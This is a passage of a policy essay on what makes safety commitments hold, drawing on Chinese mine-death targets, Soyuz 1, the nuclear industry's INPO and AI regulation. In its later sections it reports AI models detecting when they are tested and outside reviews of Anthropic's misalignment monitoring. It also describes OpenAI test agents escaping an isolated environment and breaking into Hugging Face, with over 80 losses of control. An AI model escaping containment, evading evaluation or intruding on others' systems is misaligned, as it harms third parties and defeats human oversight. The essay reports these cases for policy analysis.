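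More innocently, officials who have counted 98 deaths by November could close dangerous mines until January. The report would then be true, but the mines might reopen just as dangerous as before.

Fisman and Wang also found signs of real improvement. Accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives, which suggests that incentives work better when they reach several levels of government. But this evidence also relies on reported deaths, and city officials have more reason to hide deaths when their promotions are at stake.

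Their earlier study of listed industrial companies offers limited evidence. According to NBER's summary, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China* (2015), firms with a former senior official in top management had higher worker death rates and few if any safety inspections. The link between connections and deaths was weaker in provinces where safety regulators' promotions depended on meeting safety targets. This suggests the targets made some regulators stricter with connected firms, unless those firms became better at hiding deaths.

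The programme also had a ratchet, since one year's deaths helped determine the next year's ceiling. Soviet managers had responded to a similar rule by hiding how much their factories could produce. Fisman and Wang found no sign that provinces inflated their death counts to keep their ceilings high, perhaps because a high count is itself embarrassing.

The study therefore supports reading the decline as partly manipulation and partly real improvement, but readers can't tell from the published totals how much was real. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman advised anyone designing such incentives to expect inspectors both to make things safer and to manipulate the numbers. A safety target can be better than none, but someone other than the officials it rewards has to count the deaths.

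### Soyuz 1 and the race to the Moon

The Soviet space programme was part of a planned economy but competed with a foreign rival. In April 1967 it launched Vladimir Komarov alone in Soyuz 1, the first crewed flight of a new spacecraft. It planned to launch a second Soyuz with three cosmonauts, two of whom would spacewalk to Komarov's ship, but cancelled that launch after Soyuz 1 developed faults in orbit. Komarov came down after about 27 hours. His parachutes failed, and he died when the capsule hit the ground at 144 km/h.

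*Fifty years later*, the historian Asif Siddiqi's article in The Space Review, reconstructs the flight from recordings, memoirs and diaries. All three uncrewed test launches had failed. One spacecraft was lost during re-entry, one launch ended in an explosion that destroyed the pad, and the third capsule sank in a lake with a hole in its heat shield. Most of the engineers consulted still recommended that the next flight carry a crew.

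Soviet managers were under pressure to catch up. No Soviet cosmonaut had flown since March 1965, and NASA had completed ten crewed Gemini missions in that time. May Day and the fiftieth anniversary of the Russian Revolution were also approaching. An early principle of the space race was that a spacecraft should complete a fully successful uncrewed flight before anyone flew in it. But the managers had already taken a similar risk with Voskhod 2 in 1965, and its crew had survived.

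Siddiqi names three officials who objected to the launch and were outvoted, but none of them suspected the parachutes. According to the official investigation, air pressure inside the capsule squeezed the parachute container and jammed the main parachute. In a rival account, the fault lay with factory workers, who supposedly skipped a step and left the inside of the container rough and sticky. The Space Review notes that, on either account, the second Soyuz had the same fault and its crew would probably have died too.

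One more uncrewed flight would therefore probably have revealed the problem, which at least four drop tests had missed. The dissenters were worried about the wrong part of the spacecraft, but the delay they wanted could have saved Komarov.

The accident is good evidence that planning doesn't remove racing pressure. It doesn't show how much of the pressure came from the race, because the anniversaries would have created deadlines anyway. Haste also isn't always obvious to those involved. In March 1967, Nikolai Kamanin, the head of cosmonaut training, told Warsaw Radio that unnecessary haste had killed three American astronauts in the Apollo 1 fire that January, and that the Soviets were in no such hurry.

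Some popular versions of the story would make this a much simpler case of reckless leaders. Many come from a 2011 edition of *Starman*, by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, and historians dispute several of them:

| Popular claim | Historians' objection |
|---|---|
| Komarov was heard screaming at his superiors as he fell | The recordings show him calm, and nobody could have heard him during the final descent |
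| The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, called him in tears | No such conversation took place |
| Yuri Gagarin demanded a spacesuit at the launch so that he could go instead | Soyuz crews didn't wear spacesuits at the time |
| The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, decided to stage the meeting in orbit | The plan dated from 1965 |

The last objection comes from Siddiqi, quoted by Gizmodo. Wolchover (2011) reports in *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors* that the book's new claims all rest on one former KGB officer whom space historians had never heard of. Officials often write memos to protect themselves, so informal witnesses deserve some weight, according to a defence of *Starman* in SpaceNews. That is a fair general point, but it doesn't justify accepting claims that the recordings contradict.

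Historians accept that politicians pressed for a launch. Smithsonian magazine reports that, according to some Russian authors, Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw the rocket industry for the Communist Party, wanted the launch to happen just before a summit of Soviet-bloc leaders.

Soviet rocket designers also competed with one another. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Soviets Lost the Moon Race* describes their programme as "a socialist version of a competitive market", while NASA ran a more centralised one. After the engine designer Valentin Glushko lost the contract for the N-1 Moon rocket, he and an ally won approval in 1967 for a competing rocket, which the government later cancelled. In a market, the loser of such a contest would normally have to move on, but Soviet designers could keep powerful patrons after losing, so scarce money went to overlapping projects.

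The N-1 program was short of money and time. Its builders put 30 engines on the first stage and never tested the whole stage on the ground, because a test site would have been slow and expensive to build. All four launches failed. Siddiqi (2014), in *Fighting Each Other*, warns against assuming that Soviet science was as orderly as the state that funded it claimed to be. A planned system can therefore be under pressure to race foreign competitors while also suffering from wasteful domestic rivalry.

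### Which features AI developers share with each system

AI developers resemble competitive firms in some ways and Soviet industry in others. These comparisons suggest where neglect might occur, but they don't show whether it does.

Rivalry is the most obvious feature AI developers share with competitive firms, and even competition to be responsible can increase it. thezvi objects that the leading company in Amodei's "Race to the Top" also induces others to build stronger models. The comparison with ordinary firms no longer holds if AI speeds up AI research. Flying an aircraft doesn't help an airline build the next one faster, but an AI developer could use its current models to build better ones, so a small lead could grow quickly.

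Investors who fund an AI company's losses are somewhat like a Soviet ministry supporting a factory, but they expect a return and can refuse to provide more money, whereas a ministry would rarely let a factory close. Anthropic's November 2026 filing showed an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter, after a profit in the second. AI companies also have some obligations they can't cancel. An opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, cites a report that Anthropic had committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable. Spread evenly, the non-cancellable part would be about $41 billion a year, which the company would owe even if it released nothing new. The November filing put total spending commitments higher, at about $895 billion. Commitments this large discourage a long pause, though Anthropic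 did delay a training run by six weeks that month.

Executives decide which teams in a company get computing power, much as Soviet planners decided which factories got steel. Like a Soviet factory with only one supplier, a safety team that needs more chips usually can't buy them elsewhere. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, could do little when executives refused its requests. But almost every company allocates resources internally, and most aren't much like the Soviet Union. Executives can also reverse a bad decision within days, and researchers can resign and join a rival, as the team's co-leader Jan Leike did.

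Many customers of AI companies can switch chatbots in minutes, which gives them more freedom than Soviet buyers had. But they can't easily judge severe risks, and the victims of a biological weapon made with a model's help might never have used the model. Large customers and governments, however, can arrange their own tests, much as the Soviet defence ministry sent its own inspectors to factories.

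A developer's capability threshold also resembles a Chinese death ceiling in that the organisation producing the result is usually the one a bad result would hurt. Outsiders can try to count deaths, but not a model's dangerous abilities. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, a problem that inspectors of tanks and washing machines never faced. Even a fully independent inspector could therefore pass a dangerous model.

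### What nationalising or merging AI projects would change

These differences matter for proposals to put AI under public control. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that something as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction shouldn't belong to oligarchs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) replies that every major technological revolution prompts calls for government control.

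Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a merger of Western developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI about as capable as people. A merger would remove most of the commercial race between them, but rivalry could continue between teams inside the merged project, as it did between Soviet designers. Regulation might also reduce the race without a merger. The benefit of merging is therefore smaller than it first appears.

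Pooling Western computing power would have an uncertain effect on the race with China. It could increase the American lead, which would leave more time for caution later, as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. But China might respond by merging its own projects. If the United States created a single project to beat China, its leaders might also find it politically difficult to stop when continuing became dangerous. Soviet leaders were in a similar position in 1967, when they could have ordered another test flight but badly wanted a success.

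Public ownership would also change who pays for harm. A government can compensate more victims than a company can, which would reduce the problem that Shavell describes. But taxpayers would fund the compensation, and the officials who approved a dangerous model might lose nothing. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, claims that Anthropic and OpenAI talk about government involvement to shift their legal liabilities. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) reports his claim but notes that neither company's chief executive has mentioned nationalisation.

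Inspection could become worse if a government owned the only leading project, because it would be inspecting itself and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to find its mistakes. Even a minority stake would give the government a financial interest in faster releases. With only one leading project, users would have no better alternative. Forethought suggests letting several companies adapt and sell the project's models, but warns that this would be easier to reverse than real competition because it would depend on policy.

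Someone who stands to gain from a merger may also sincerely believe in it. In 1965 the Soviet chief designer Sergei Korolev urged the government to run one lunar programme instead of two. According to the official history published by NASA, the proposal made some sense, but Korolev partly wanted to protect his own monopoly.

Forethought is very unsure, but its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate so much power. A single project would be easier to pause than several competing ones if its owner wanted to. But it would face the same technical difficulties, since a state-owned model could recognise a test as easily as a privately owned one.

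## What makes a safety commitment hold

Public and private organisations have both broken safety commitments, so the terms of a commitment may matter more than who owns the organisation that makes it. Suppose a company that considers only its costs has promised safety work that costs $20 million a year, and the penalty for skipping the work is $100 million. The company will pay the penalty only if the promise is clear enough for someone to prove a breach, an inspector finds the breach, and an authority imposes the penalty. If each of these has an even chance, the expected penalty is $12.5 million, and the company saves money by breaking its promise. Making any one of them certain would raise the expected penalty to $25 million, and the company would do the work.

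Keeping the promise can also cost more than $20 million if rivals skip the work and win customers by doing so, and no penalty will help if nobody knows how to do the work. A commitment is therefore most likely to hold if its duties are specific enough to check, independent inspectors check them, the penalty for a breach exceeds the gain, rivals have the same duties, and companies are able to meet them. Companies sometimes take costly precautions without any of these conditions, as Anthropic did when it delayed a training run in November 2026, but outsiders can't count on that.

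### The drawback of each condition

A specific duty is easier to check but goes out of date sooner. A legislator in 2023 might reasonably have required every model to pass a particular safety test, but by 2026 some models could tell when they were being tested. Bengio and colleagues call the wider problem an "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Legislators can reduce the problem by specifying things that go out of date slowly, such as deadlines and the records an inspector may see, and by giving technical rules an expiry date. But a law that doesn't specify the method gives companies room to argue about whether they have complied.

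Soviet factory inspectors and Boeing's in-house inspectors depended on the people they checked. The Soviet army got better results from inspectors who worked for the customer. But independent inspectors may know too little. With AI, many of the people who understand the strongest models work for the companies that build them, and an outsider has to see trade secrets to find anything important.

Heavy penalties give a company more reason to hide a breach. Suppose skipping the safety work saves $20 million, and a company that conceals this has a 20% chance of being caught. To deter skipping, the penalty must be more than $20 million for a company that confesses and more than $100 million for one caught concealing the breach. Raising both penalties by the same proportion wouldn't make confession any more attractive, because the choice between confessing and concealing depends on the ratio of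 the two penalties.

Extending a rule to every rival takes time and can weaken it. Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree on a rule themselves, as the companies calling for a joint slowdown have found. A government can impose one on all of them, but a standard every developer will accept may be one the least careful developer already meets.

If a law requires only what companies can achieve, companies will help decide what is achievable. In 2025, Anthropic narrowed its own security standard so that it no longer had to stop skilled insiders. A developer can meet almost any safety rule by not building the system, so when a company calls a rule impossible to meet, it often means impossible without stopping development. Legislators who wouldn't accept a halt should avoid writing a rule that requires one, because companies will expect exemptions, as Soviet factories often received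 in 1987.

### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a useful test of these conditions because it is voluntary and has lasted for more than 45 years. American electricity companies founded it in 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. According to a volume published by the National Academies, an industry committee had recommended it as a long-term solution to operating problems at plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls this step unusual because the companies oversaw INPO but also gave it ample authority to press each of them to change.

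INPO monitors operating data and sends teams to inspect every plant. The teams include experienced operators, some on loan from other companies, who know where problems are often missed and aren't paid by the plant they are checking. INPO then scores each plant from 1 (best) to 4. It doesn't publish the scores, which makes staff more willing to be frank but prevents the public from checking whether INPO is too lenient.

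A poor score embarrasses a chief executive in front of people whose opinion matters. The chief executives meet several times a year. Claims Journal (2010) reports that they must attend the meeting on plant evaluations, where those whose plants performed poorly have to answer for the results. The chairman of one company with dozens of power stations said he always knew how his two reactors were doing but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units.

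Poor performers can also lose money. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers refer to INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what premium. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, thinks a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. He traces INPO's origin to the Price-Anderson Act. This federal law requires every reactor owner to help pay for a serious accident at any one plant, so each owner has a direct financial interest in the safety of the others' reactors.

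INPO nearly meets all five conditions. It has written performance criteria, and every American utility with a nuclear plant is a member. Its best practices come from plants that already follow them, so a member can hardly argue that they are impossible.

The performance record is good but hard to interpret. No American reactor has had an accident like Three Mile Island since INPO began, although in 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Roughly 100 reactors over 47 years make about 4,700 reactor-years. If the risk without INPO had been one serious accident in 500 reactor-years, the chance of going that long without one would be less than one in 10,000. If it had been one in 5,000, the chance would be 39%. The country had only several hundred reactor-years of experience before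 Three Mile Island, too few for that one accident to show which rate is closer to the truth. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, so the record can't be attributed to INPO alone.

The evidence on everyday reliability is better. MIT research from 1998, which Camacho cites, modelled INPO's effects and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. An INPO executive estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Much of what INPO asks for therefore pays for itself, as Hausman's study of reactor sales also suggested, so INPO's success is weaker evidence that an industry can make its members pay for precautions that matter only in a catastrophe.

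### Whether INPO could work alone

The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But INPO, unlike the NRC, can't close a plant. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a damning letter to the company, whose top executives left. Pressure from other companies seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

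The NRC now plans to inspect plants less often, and Nieh has justified this partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If that culture depends partly on the regulator, inspecting less often could weaken it.

A shared reputation was also necessary but not sufficient. Chemical companies had one after Bhopal, but their Responsible Care program still failed to reduce their pollution. Its members didn't have to admit outside inspectors until 2005 and had no equivalent of the nuclear insurance arrangements.

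INPO's influence may not extend to new reactor companies. Nine firms, many of them start-ups, are in a federal programme to build advanced reactors quickly, but in April 2026 only one belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. Oklo, another of the nine, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit because nobody yet knew how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Most of these firms have never built a reactor, so they haven't seen INPO save anyone money. An accident at one of them could still damage every other company in the industry.

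AI developers would find INPO harder to copy than its voluntary status suggests. A utility loses little by telling another how it fixed a pump, but an AI company that explains how it made a model more reliable may help a competitor take its customers.

### Four sets of AI rules

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No annual audit |
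| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No annual audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025, voluntary | Outside evaluators for the riskiest models, with exceptions |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anyone can check whether a company met a deadline, but the requirements for the framework's contents are much less specific because SB 53 lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. A company can also revise its framework if it publishes the changes and its reasons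 within 30 days. It can therefore avoid punishment for breaking a rule by rewriting the rule first. Companies dropped their pledges to pause by rewriting their rules in this way.

Anthropic has a separate framework for its legal duties, which Nathan Calvin criticised as weaker than the company's own policy. In a reply that thezvi reproduces, Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a fair aim in a changing field, but in this case the company decides how much of it to have.

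The law firm Morrison Foerster identifies Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor could find that a company had not followed its framework, but if the framework requires little, the audit may add no more than certification did to Responsible Care.

The EU code is more detailed and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that don't sign, such as Meta, must show compliance another way. Signatories agree to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models, unless they can't find qualified ones.

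Companies can meet nearly all of these requirements, since the leading developers had already published frameworks before any law required them to. This probably helped the laws pass, but it also means the laws require little that those companies weren't already doing.

### A fine worth eight minutes of revenue

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act sets the same maximum for a first violation. According to its November filing, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

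The AI Act is much tougher on paper. It lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it set August 2026 as the date these fines could begin. But the percentage applies to the previous year's turnover, which can be much lower than a fast-growing company's current revenue. For Anthropic, a fine in 2026 would be based on 2025 turnover, which included only $1.4 billion from the third quarter.

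| Penalty | Equivalent in Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter 2026 rate |
|---|---|
| $1 million, with a 10% chance of having to pay | 47 seconds |
| $1 million, certain | 8 minutes |
| 3% of turnover, if 2025 revenue was four times that year's third quarter | 22 hours |
| 3% of turnover, at the current rate | 11 days |

Whether a fine deters a breach depends on how it compares with the gain from the breach. Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week in revenue. If skipping a test let it release a model early, and this raised one week's revenue by 0.1%, the extra $1.3 million would exceed the maximum fine even if detection were certain. Revenue isn't profit, and the company made an operating loss that quarter, but firms in a race also value customers for their future spending.

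Breaking a safety commitment has consequences beyond fines. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* argued that companies could violate voluntary commitments "without serious repercussions". A reader who had worked on such commitments in other industries called this an oversimplification. A company that breaks a commitment looks untrustworthy to its staff and regulators. It may be liable for deceptive advertising if it used the commitment to sell a product, and a listed company may be liable for misleading its shareholders. Large organisations also find it easier to set up a safety team than to abolish one.

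Some of these costs could be far larger than the fine. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so a breach that took 1% off that value would cost them almost $10 billion. The company's shares have traded publicly since November, so such losses would be visible and would give shareholders a reason to sue. But investors may not react this way, since Anthropic faced no obvious penalty when it dropped its pledge to pause. A small fine may still be useful if it comes with an official finding that the company broke the law, because customers and courts can use that finding.

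### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic test what outside scrutiny can achieve without legal powers. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reassurance won't last as models improve. The reviewers called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

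Outside reviewers read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published report would therefore have been too optimistic, which is a strong argument for letting outside reviewers see more than the public can.

| METR's review, 2026 | What Anthropic could do | Main finding |
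|---|---|---|
| May, on AI automating research | – | The February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low |
| 20 October, on misalignment | Veto or redact the review | Risk probably low, but the evidence was inadequate |
| 5 November, on AI automating research | Redact non-public information | Risk low, but Anthropic had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold by July |

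The finding in the first row comes from the original version of a review by METR (2026). Anthropic did not use its veto or redact anything in October, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after hearing from the company. Even so, when a company can block a review, the public sees only the reviews it allows.

November's reviewers had far more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the risk report and extensive internal data. Five days after METR published it, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI research. The review may not have prompted the announcement, since both organisations were looking at much of the same evidence. But the outside reviewers were at least willing to say publicly that Anthropic might have passed the threshold months earlier.

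That access came with limits on what could be published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions prevent readers from checking METR's reasoning, so they have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic. That is still an improvement. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, although it depends on the companies for access and for free use of their models.

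METR had started all of this work before Anthropic offered it better terms. On 15 October the company announced that six METR staff now had almost the same access as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. This arrangement meets the inspection condition far better than the October review did. But the evaluators still can't delay a release, and a critical review doesn't raise the company's insurance premium the way a poor INPO score can.

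### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", saying that OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

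OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If other companies have the same problem, that is a reason to cover them too, but a weak defence of OpenAI's own precautions.

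IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) sets out the state's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The second is that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a whole community. Both claims rest on general laws that predate modern AI. SB 53 might have been harder to use, because it treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody has reported any injuries from the attack.

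The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends mostly on what counts as a violation. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If each incident were one violation, 80 incidents would cost a defendant $200,000. About 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and counting each of them would bring the penalty to $1.75 million. If a court instead counted each misled user, a million users would bring the penalty to $2.5 billion.

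California has also asked the court to make OpenAI give up any profit from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests models. Taking back the profit removes the gain from a breach but adds no penalty, so a company that expected to escape half the time would still expect to come out ahead. An order to change testing could matter more, because OpenAI would have to answer to a judge if it ignored the terms. The suit also shows that a state can sue without waiting for a catastrophe whose damages exceed a company's assets, the case in which Shavell found that liability works worst.

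The suit may discourage honesty, since the figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself. AI companies have often disclosed such escapes weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. In September OpenAI adopted a policy of disclosing incidents even when it is unsure that they are significant, which it may now regret. A broader legal duty to report would help, because companies could then be penalised for staying silent. Bonta does accuse OpenAI of leaving detailed questions unanswered, so a company can't assume that saying less is safer.

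The case shows that AI developers can be sued over unsafe testing, but no court has ruled on any of the claims, so it does not yet show that developers will lose.

### The case against binding rules

Large companies may shape the rules to suit themselves. New York's revenue threshold partly addresses this concern by sparing small developers compliance costs, but it doesn't affect who drafts the law. In 2026 Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. thezvi thought the bill was not clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin objected that the government would find it extremely difficult to block a dangerous system under the bill. Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but pointed out that the company had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than California passed. A weak federal law that replaced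 all state laws would be much worse than a weak state law, because other states could no longer pass stricter ones.

Binding rules can also produce compliance only on paper. A company can hire lawyers to write a framework and file every report on time without changing how its engineers work. Boeing had made formal commitments to its regulator and prosecutors for years before workers left the bolts out of a door plug. Specific paperwork still has some value, because it contains statements that a regulator can try to prove false. California's case against OpenAI relies partly on what the company had said about its own safety.

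The hardest objection to answer is that no single law can reach every developer. A strict rule in California may slow a careful company there while a careless one abroad carries on. The nuclear industry may soon have the same problem with its start-ups. The Center for AI Safety suggested placing legal duties on chip designers, chip makers and cloud providers, since every developer of a large model needs a lot of computing power and few companies supply it. These duties would reach many developers that a state law can't, but not someone who downloads a finished model and removes its safeguards, because that takes far less computing power than building one.
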